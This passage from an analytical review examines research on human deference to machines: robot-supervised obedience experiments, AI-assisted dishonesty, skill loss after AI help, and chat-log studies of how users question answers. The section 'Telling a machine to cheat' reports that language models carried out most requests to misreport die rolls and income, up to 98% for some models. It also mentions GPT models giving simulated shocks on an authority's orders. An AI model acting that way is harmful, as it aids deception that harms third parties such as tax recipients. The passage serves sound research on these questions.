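These experiments all vary features of the machine's reply, and none isolates the effect of having the user write a request, as an instruction-following interface does. Adam and colleagues' participants read a computer's output, Kim and colleagues' participants read answers to preset questions, and Anderl and colleagues' participants watched recordings of someone else's request. In Melumad and Yun's second experiment, everyone typed a query, so typing one could not explain the difference between the groups. The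 students who used ChatGPT to research sunscreen wrote prompts, but they also received different material than the students who used Google.

Writing the prompt might make a user either more or less likely to defer to the answer. A user who has worded a question herself may feel that the answer belongs to her and be slower to doubt it. But she may also have thought harder about what she wanted to know, and she can object and ask again. Coeckelbergh worries that masters come to depend on their machines, which suggests that giving orders is part of the problem, but Marcuse's motorist became compliant by following signs, without giving any orders.

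In the film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, results were similar whether people chose to ask for the AI's advice or it appeared automatically. This suggests that people can defer to an answer they never requested. But the comparison is between separate experiments, and asking for advice on a fixed question involves much less than composing a prompt.

A fairly simple experiment with three groups could test this directly. The first group would write their own prompts but receive prepared answers, half of them wrong, regardless of how they worded the prompts. Each person in the second group would see the prompts and answers of someone in the first, and the third group would read only the answers, presented as documents. If the first group followed the wrong answers most often, that would indicate that giving the instruction itself increases deference. If all three groups followed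 them equally often, the concern would apply just as much to unrequested summaries at the top of search pages.

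## Experiments in which machines give or carry out orders

People who take advice usually want the promised result, but people may obey an order even when they would rather not do what it requires. In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began the best-known experiments on obedience, and researchers have since adapted his procedure to test whether people obey machines.

### Milgram's procedure and the dispute over it

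Milgram recruited people for what he described as a study of punishment and learning. Each participant played a teacher who had to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every mistake. The shock machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks, but in most versions he cried out and demanded to be released. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four prods in order, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice, you must continue".

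In a famous version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people went to the maximum of 450 volts. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) reports that psychiatrists had predicted about one person in a thousand would. Milgram ran more than 20 versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum.

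Obedience depended heavily on the set-up. In the standard version, 25 of 40 participants continued to the end. The number fell to 9 of 40 when the experimenter left the room after giving his instructions, and to one of 40 when participants could choose the voltage themselves. It rose to 37 of 40 when participants only read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks.

Milgram thought that obedient participants were in an "agentic state", seeing themselves as instruments of the experimenter's will and passing responsibility to him. *Shock Treatment* argues instead that people continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims and saw him as a partner. The best evidence for this is that almost everyone who heard the fourth prod, the only clear order, refused to go on. Those people had already resisted three prods, so they may have been about to stop anyway, but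 the fourth prod was also the least effective in a later experiment that gave different prods to different people.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram. They argue that a professor's polite request can feel like an order, and that the fourth prod failed because it broke a promise that participants could leave at any time. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test, a result that is hard to explain by devotion to science. They acknowledge that one of Milgram's findings doesn't fit their position well. When he asked participants afterwards who was responsible for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient ones blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves.

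People may also have continued because they found it embarrassing to defy someone to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which about 55% of people went to the end when stopping required confronting the experimenter directly, compared with about 11% when it did not.

These explanations lead to different expectations about obedience to machines. A robot could take over the experimenter's role, so it might produce an agentic state in participants. But people should find a robot less embarrassing to defy than a human, and may be less inclined to see it as a partner.

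### Robots that supervise dull work

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports a University of Manitoba experiment that replaced the shocks with a boring task. Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants changed file extensions from .jpg to .png, supposedly to supply data for a machine learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. If they tried to stop, the supervisor prodded them with lines such as "We haven't collected enough data yet" and "The experiment requires that you continue".

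A 27-year-old actor in a lab coat supervised half of the participants, and a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice, supervised the others. Under the actor, 86% of participants worked for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% under the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and many then continued working. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

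The experiment shows that the robot had less authority than the actor, but not how much of the 46% was due to the robot. No group worked without a supervisor, and a notice on the screen asking for more data might also have kept some people there.

The same laboratory then tested robots with different bodies. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, found that about half of participants kept going when a robot gave the orders, and that the robot's body made no detectable difference. Participants obeyed a robot that looked like a computer server about as much as they obeyed the humanoid.

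In Poland, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. They found that 63% of people obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a person. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, people renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the person, so many of those who kept working for the robot were evidently making little effort.

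*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured how long people kept practising a task after they first asked to stop. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach gave feedback. They could ask to move on to a test when they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising. The fifth request ended the task. The researchers ran the experiment with 60 civilians and then with 91 cadets from the US Air Force Academy.

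| Coach | Extra practice, civilians | Extra practice, cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | not used | 7.8 minutes |

The differences between the robots were small enough to be due to chance, so neither a humanlike shape nor an imposing size seems to have helped. The half of the civilians who saw their coach only on live video practised for somewhat less time than those who had the coach beside them, but the evidence for that effect was borderline. Cadets, whose training emphasises following orders, continued for about as long under a robot as civilians did.

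These people may not have been obeying. The coach's second prod was "Your performance could be improved", which is a reason to practise before a test. Someone who believed it and carried on was taking advice. The file task is a better test of obedience because renaming more files did not benefit the participant.

### Orders to hurt someone, and directions in a fire

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used a version of Milgram's task that stops at the tenth switch, 150 volts, to spare participants the most severe stress. A professor gave the orders to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20. Science in Poland reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

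The result suggests that a robot can get people to do something they believe is painful to someone else. It is much weaker evidence that robots have as much authority as professors. With 18 of 20 people obeying, the true rate in either group could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. The shortened Polish procedure could also have hidden a difference, because it ends at 150 volts, the point at which Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out and his participants were most likely to stop. People might stop obeying a robot sooner than a professor once the learner started to plead.

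The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a fire emergency that Paul Robinette and colleagues simulated in the United States. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

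All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. The researchers tested another 16 people in smaller follow-ups in which the robot failed more obviously. Participants began to question the robot when it made clear mistakes during the emergency itself, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggest that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. But the volunteers presumably wanted to get out of the building and the robot offered a way out, so they were relying on it more than obeying it. They also had some reason to trust it. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still have correct information about fire exits, and volunteers who had followed it all session could reasonably assume that the building's managers had put it there to guide people out.

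### The robot or the people behind it

In all of these experiments, a researcher had put the robot in charge. In Manitoba, the researchers also said that they were testing the robot for the engineering department. A participant who kept renaming files may have been complying with the university and treating the robot as a way of relaying its orders. The Manitoba paper suggests that people may deflect the authority role "from the robot to a person", in a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

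The failure to find an effect of the robot's body fits this reading. If authority comes from the role, it shouldn't matter much whether a humanoid or a disc on wheels fills it. Another experiment also suggests that robots have little authority of their own. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes how the robot Pepper helped 32 volunteers with simple tasks such as memorising sequences. Pepper was less persuasive when the researchers introduced it as an authority figure than when they introduced it as a peer.

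However, the institution cannot fully explain why people obeyed. The human supervisors in Manitoba and the human coaches in the study by Haring and colleagues represented the same institutions as the robots, yet people obeyed the humans for longer. A human seems to add pressure to obey, perhaps because refusing someone face to face is embarrassing.

An institution's prestige may also matter less than people assume. The number of participants who went to the end of Milgram's experiment fell from 26 of 40 to 20 when he changed only the actors at Yale, and to 19 when he moved the experiment to a dingy office in Bridgeport. Textbooks often attribute the Bridgeport result to the loss of Yale's name, but most of the drop came before the move, and the setting is not among the eight factors that mattered in the *Meta-Milgram* analysis. Participants probably needed someone with a recognised role in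 the task, and a robot can have such a role if a person gives it one.

To find out whether a robot's authority comes from the machine or its backers, researchers would have to keep the robot the same and vary who had put it in charge. If people obeyed it just as often when they didn't know who owned it, the authority would come from the machine itself.

### Telling a machine to cheat

Instruction-following interfaces normally put the user in the experimenter's position of giving orders. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people become less honest in that position. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned them four extra cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers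 varied how these participants could instruct it.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, honest or not | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

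The first experiment had 597 participants, and a second with 801 produced nearly the same figures.

The researchers explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat. Someone who cheats by giving the machine rules has to write down the lie, for example "if the die shows 1, report 6", whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't. The machine then generates the false reports needed for profit, and the person can think of the lie as the machine's idea or avoid thinking about it at all. People could therefore shift responsibility to the machine that carried out their order, much as Milgram's obedient participants could shift it to the person who gave them orders.

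This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have produced an honesty rate of about 14%, which is close to the observed rate. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting because it looked like a sensible compromise. The dial also presented profit as a legitimate goal, which people may have taken as permission from the researchers. Changing the labels at its two ends didn't change the results, but the new labels also mentioned profit.

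Vagueness can't explain the first drop in the table either, because people who wrote rules had to spell out every lie. About a quarter of them still cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this result, which suggests that people find it easier to have a lie told for them than to tell it themselves, even when they have to compose it.

People also did not seem to seek out vague instructions as a way to avoid blame. In the second experiment, they could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so whichever method of giving instructions they were offered. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague.

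In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. The writers said that about 25% of their instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, so some writers may have hinted at cheating they would not admit to. People did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a later experiment on reporting taxable income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to cheat only slightly more, intending machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents 85%.

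The language models carried out requests for full cheating more often than the human agents did. The human agents were paid to follow instructions, but they carried out only about 25% to 40% of these requests across the die and tax tasks. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task, where GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

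General reminders about honesty had little effect on the three newer models. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Developers would struggle to write such a sentence for every task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often.

Refusing a dishonest order prevents the act and also makes the person who gave the order either drop it or defend it. A user whose assistant always complies has one less reason to consider whether the request was a good one.

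### Orders in a chat window

Chat assistants lack most of what made people obey in these experiments. They usually have no role that entitles them to give orders, and a user who wants to stop can close the window without offending anyone. Far fewer of Milgram's participants continued to the final shock when the experimenter left the room. A recent Polish experiment by Dolinski, with 40 people in each of four conditions, also found that the experimenter's physical presence increased obedience. Obedience in the strict sense is therefore probably rare in chats, except where the software carries an employer's authority or a user asks to be given orders.

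The explanation based on shared aims gives more reason for concern. If people in Milgram's laboratory responded to requests and justifications but resisted orders, an assistant can direct someone without giving orders. It suggests actions that serve a goal the user chose and gives reasons for them, so the user has nothing to resist. But following such suggestions is reliance or deference, and experiments on obedience are a poor guide to how often it happens.

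Some studies adapt Milgram's experiment by having a language model play the participant. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT models, acting as Milgram's teachers, gave a stranger increasingly strong shocks when an authority told them to. The models may have been repeating a famous story. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which put language models through several classic psychology experiments, found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. These results concern how models behave and can't show whether people would obey a chatbot. The file-renaming task could easily be adapted to test that by having an assistant supervise it through a chat window, with an employer's name attached for half of the participants.

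The experiments by Köbis and colleagues apply more directly to chat assistants, because in some of them people wrote prompts to the same kind of model. In those experiments, instructions in ordinary language led to about as much cheating as explicit rules and much less than the dial. But the task was simple, and anyone who wanted false reports more or less had to ask for them. Someone who tells an AI agent to get a refund from an airline doesn't have to say whether it may invent a medical emergency. The longer and more complicated the task, the more a typed request resembles the dial, since the user names a result and leaves the method to the machine.

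## Experiments on thinking during and after AI assistance

A user who names a result and leaves the method to an assistant skips the work of finding the method. Critics fear that people therefore think less while using the assistant, and also that they think worse once it is gone. The first can happen without the second. A calculator, for example, is meant to spare its user arithmetic, and her mental arithmetic may be just as good the next day. To show the more lasting harm, researchers have to take the tool away and compare its users with people who never had it. The analyst who stopped checking spreadsheet formulas is an invented example that assumes this harm, so it is not evidence for it.

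### Judging evidence with a chatbot at hand

Zhi and colleagues varied when people could use a chatbot and how long they had, and measured critical thinking by scoring their essays. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in return for dropping lawsuits. They had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up claims, repetition and writing errors. Participants then summarised the documents from memory.

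| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

There is strong evidence that the effect of when people got the chatbot depended on how much time they had, but weaker evidence about particular groups. With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored reliably higher on their essays than those who got it near the end, but not reliably higher than those who never had it. With thirty minutes, no two groups' scores differed reliably. The harm to memory was clearer. People who had the chatbot throughout the thirty minutes recalled fewer documents than people without it, and they were also worse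 at judging which documents to trust, getting 34% right compared with 44%.

Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not supplied. An extra twenty minutes added about two such arguments for people who started alone and almost none for people who started with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that early help anchors people to their first thoughts. But this measure favours people without a chatbot, because every argument they made counted as their own. People with constant access for thirty minutes saw nearly seven valid arguments in the chatbot's replies, and they might have thought of some of those anyway.

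Using the chatbot late in the task had some benefit. People who got the chatbot for the last ten of thirty minutes made about as many arguments as people without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the offer, and after consulting the chatbot they added about two arguments each in favour of the offer.

Participants in all groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that link AI use with weaker thinking.

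### Brain recordings of essay writers

A smaller experiment attracted much more publicity. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Connectivity, meaning how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related, was weakest in the ChatGPT group. Those writers also felt less ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later.

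In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thought. They also point out that Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer significant connections therefore did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. They estimate that a study of this design needed about 159 people, and they could not tell how Kosmyna and colleagues had corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests.

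ChatGPT users had trouble quoting their essays because people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences a machine wrote for them. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tools. The ChatGPT users' trouble quoting shows that they had processed their essays less, but it is weak evidence about their ability to think.

Only the fourth session tested what happened after AI assistance. Eighteen people returned and swapped conditions, so former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced brain connectivity in some frequency bands. However, nobody wrote without tools for a fourth time, so there was no proper group to compare them with. Stanković and colleagues add that participants were writing on topics they had already covered, and familiarity could have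 changed their brain activity. Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT users underperformed "over four months", but participants wrote only a handful of essays in that time. The team describes the study as preliminary on its *Your Brain on ChatGPT* web page.

### Taking the assistant away

Much larger trials tested what people could do without the assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the 12th problem, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants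 could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

The other two experiments followed the same plan, one with fractions again and the next with reading comprehension. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
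| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is unreliable because the exclusions were uneven. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, who could pass by copying answers even if they could not do fractions. Under the extreme assumption that none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, both full groups would have scored about 55% and the gap would disappear.

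In the second experiment, Grace Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of people with the assistant and 13% of the control group. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the better estimate and amounts to one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people did worse after using the assistant than that they gave up sooner.

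When asked how they had used the assistant, 61% of participants said mainly for direct answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted hints may have been keener or better at fractions, so the gap may not be due to asking for hints. The groups did not differ reliably on the three easy problems, but a difference would be hard to detect with so few easy problems.

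This problem is clearer among the people who said they had not used the assistant at all. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Both groups had worked alone, so ignoring an assistant is unlikely to explain the 12-point difference. The non-users were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and people who asked for hints could have differed from those who asked for answers in a similar way.

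Random assignment still shows that having the assistant available lowered scores on average. If it made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the scores of those who asked for answers would have had to drop from about 75% to 65% to account for the whole loss. That is plausible, but a proper test would randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only hints, as Bastani and colleagues did with high-school students.

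### Reading without help

In the reading experiment, each problem had two short texts and a multiple-choice question about how they related. In one problem, an analyst predicts that new bus lanes will make commuters worse off, and two economists argue that studies making such predictions stop too early. Participants had to work out how the economists would respond to the analyst. This task is closer to critical thinking than fraction problems are, and the 13-point gap was larger than in the fractions experiment.

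The reading experiment also suggests that people who had used the assistant may have made less effort afterwards. Missed practice is a less likely cause here than with fractions, because people can get noticeably quicker at fractions over a dozen problems, but five short passages are unlikely to make an adult a much better reader. Those who had used the assistant also skipped more often, and skips included answers given within five seconds, too fast to have read the texts.

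Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither idea. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool halfway through a task that paid them the same either way. In the later experiments, the researchers tried to allow for this by giving the control group a sidebar too and removing it at the same point. But that sidebar held only worked examples people had already seen or general reading tips, so losing it would have bothered them much less.

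### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on what they had been trying to learn.

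The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the total, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They were not reliably faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant, but they all finished, while four people without AI ran out of time. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had practised the skill those questions tested.

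Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
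|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

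The groups are very small, and participants again chose their own approach. Those who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect of people who were struggling anyway.

The recordings also show that some participants reread the task and reworded their question, taking as long as six minutes over one message. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this helped them learn, and that tools which write code without being prompted would do more harm. Nobody has tested this, but if they are right, having to state a request makes people think a little more than they would if the tool simply acted.

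Shen and Tamkin found in an early pilot that 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so they checked screen recordings in the main study. Grace Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools, so some of the "unaided" answers in their experiments may have come from an AI.

### Missed practice and lost skill

A programmer who never learns Trio because an assistant wrote the code has missed practice, while one who could once find errors in Trio programs and no longer can has lost a skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes using an existing ability from forming a new one. Missed practice is a normal result of handing work over and is often harmless, as when a pharmacist gets help with their taxes. Losing a skill is more dangerous because people may keep relying on an ability they no longer have.

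Shen and Tamkin's experiment is a clear case of missed practice, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. The fraction experiments are harder to classify. People who asked for direct answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, while the control group scored about the same on both. The drop could reflect missed practice rather than a lost skill, because the final problems were harder and practice probably made up for the extra difficulty in the control group. One of the three final problems was also identical to an earlier one, which gave an advantage to anyone who had already worked it out.

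Adults are also unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes. Grace Liu and colleagues could have measured how much the warm-up helped by including a group that watched a film instead of practising. If that group had also solved 71%, the assistant would have done no harm beyond replacing practice.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI. They randomly varied the cost of asking for help, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked did worse afterwards than those who didn't, and those who reasoned more on their own improved more. This again suggests that AI help can hurt later performance by reducing practice. However, people chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although a statistical model allowed for differences in initial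 ability.

The best-known evidence of a lost skill comes from a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at several centres, cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI to help spot them, and in 22.4% afterwards. These doctors already had the skill, and a fall of this size would matter to patients. But the study compared two periods without assigning anyone to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered the rate.

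### Experiments that found no harm

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem. Participants had to read several sources, work out what had gone wrong and reply to an email from their boss. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Then, without AI, everyone explained the root cause and answered recall questions.

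People who had used the assistant did no worse on these questions. Those with less education scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than their counterparts without AI, enough to move an average person past about 7% of the group. They had gained far more, 1.24 standard deviations, on the task itself.

The results may differ from those of Grace Liu and colleagues partly because the Argentine participants could earn about $18 for good work, including on the follow-up, which gave them more reason to keep trying without the assistant. The follow-up questions also concerned the problem participants had just worked on, so they could repeat the assistant's diagnosis from memory. The result therefore does not show that they could diagnose a new problem. Among heavy users of the assistant, those who also put sustained effort into the task did much better on the follow-up, but they may have been more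 diligent to start with.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a game in which players try to hold as many discs as possible. AI help improved their play, but when they later played alone, they did about as well as people who had never had it. Players who had often explained their thinking to the AI did better than the unaided group, but they had chosen to explain it, so the explaining may not have caused the difference. People who had used AI also rated their success in the later, unassisted games more highly than the unaided group did, although they had not played reliably better.

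These results are evidence against a general rule that people think worse after using AI. They don't contradict the fraction experiments, because a loss of six percentage points is small enough to disappear with a different task, better pay or fewer participants.

### Evidence over months and years

Most of these sessions lasted well under an hour and the follow-up tests came immediately, so the experiments can't show whether small losses add up over a year or disappear by the next morning. The experiments also differ from daily use, where people rarely lose their assistant without warning in the middle of a task and have time to learn which work to do themselves.

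The longest records come from schools and colleges. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In a separate placement test, a similar but smaller fall appeared only when students worked unsupervised. It is hard to think of a cause other than AI that fits this pattern.

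The researchers then looked at supervised questions that tested whether students had retained what they learned. The odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. This would lower a student's chance of being right from 60% to about 53%, for example. The estimate is uncertain, as the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and the researchers did not know which students had used AI. Still, this is the best evidence that the harm seen in short experiments also occurs in ordinary study and outlasts the session. The students were still learning, which suggests that the harm came from missed practice.

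Findings over shorter periods are mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a several-week study in which AI helped people immediately. Over the weeks, their accuracy before each use of AI did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items right after using it declined.

Experience and motivation may also make a difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold for users on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of those competitions, a larger shift towards practice with these signs was associated with better results without AI. This suggests that some people can use AI heavily and keep learning, but it does not show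 that AI made them better, because the competitions select people who have acquired the skill.

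## Records of real conversations with assistants

Most participants in the experiments worked on questions that researchers had chosen, often for a small payment. Conversation logs show what people do with their own questions. A log contains the user's requests, the assistant's answers and whatever the user typed next, and researchers can analyse hundreds of thousands of logs at once.

Logs don't record users' private doubts, what they do after the chat, or checks they make outside it, such as the pharmacist's phone call. Logs also rarely indicate whether an answer was right, so researchers can't use them to count how often people follow wrong answers, as they could in the laboratory experiments.

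Researchers also struggle to get conversation logs, because companies hold most of them. Anthropic says outside researchers can use the analyses that companies publish, which often focus on what the company wanted to know, or public collections, which lean towards casual use. The best-known public collection, WildChat, comes from two chatbots run by the Allen Institute for AI. Users got free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed to let the institute publish their conversations without their names. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that nobody knows who these users are, and that the collection contains more heavy users than a random sample of Microsoft Copilot chats. People who know that strangers may read their chats probably also leave out their most personal decisions.

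### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin combined WildChat with ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from about 98,000 English conversations. A language model set aside about a quarter of the pairs, mostly because the answer made no checkable claim or the user didn't respond to it. It classified the user's messages in the other 368,644 as checking (asking for evidence or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer or proposing an alternative) or accepting (carrying on without visibly doing either). Accepting therefore includes users who had doubts but didn't express them.

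Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers. The rate was higher in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%), perhaps partly because people like to share chats in which they caught the assistant making a mistake.

The 28.7% covers only answers that users replied to, because the researchers couldn't classify the rest, so it doesn't mean that people question more than a quarter of all the answers they get. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that 63% contained only one request. Users who leave without replying aren't counted in the 28.7%, whether or not they were satisfied with the answer.

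The labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed 200 messages from each class and agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. The true rate of scrutiny would be about 40% if all the wrongly labelled acceptances were really checks or challenges, and could be as low as 26% if none of them were. Nobody else labelled the same messages, so it is unclear whether two people would classify them the same way.

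### Claims of authority and admissions of doubt

About 31.9% of the qualifying answers invoked an outside authority in general terms, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% gave a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because Biswas and Lin searched for these answers with a list of phrases, and a check of about 20 examples suggested that a third of the matches were mistakes. Correcting for this would reduce the figure to about 21%.

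The second figure may understate what users saw. The saved ChatGPT and Gemini conversations had no separate record of sources, so links that appeared beside an answer may be missing. Perplexity, a search service, displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its saved answers contained a web address. Even allowing for missing links, many users seem to have read that research supported a claim without being told which research.

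Answers that contained a web address drew about 1.7 times as many checks per acceptance, and about 1.9 times as many challenges per acceptance, as answers without one. The links may not have caused this, since sceptical users are more likely to have asked for a source.

Biswas and Lin also compared answers that expressed doubt with answers that did not, adjusting for topic, length, model and position in the conversation. The table shows how much the number of checks and challenges per acceptance changed when the answer expressed doubt.

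| Topic of the user's first message | Checks | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | +10% | +4% |
| Technical help | +8% | −14% |
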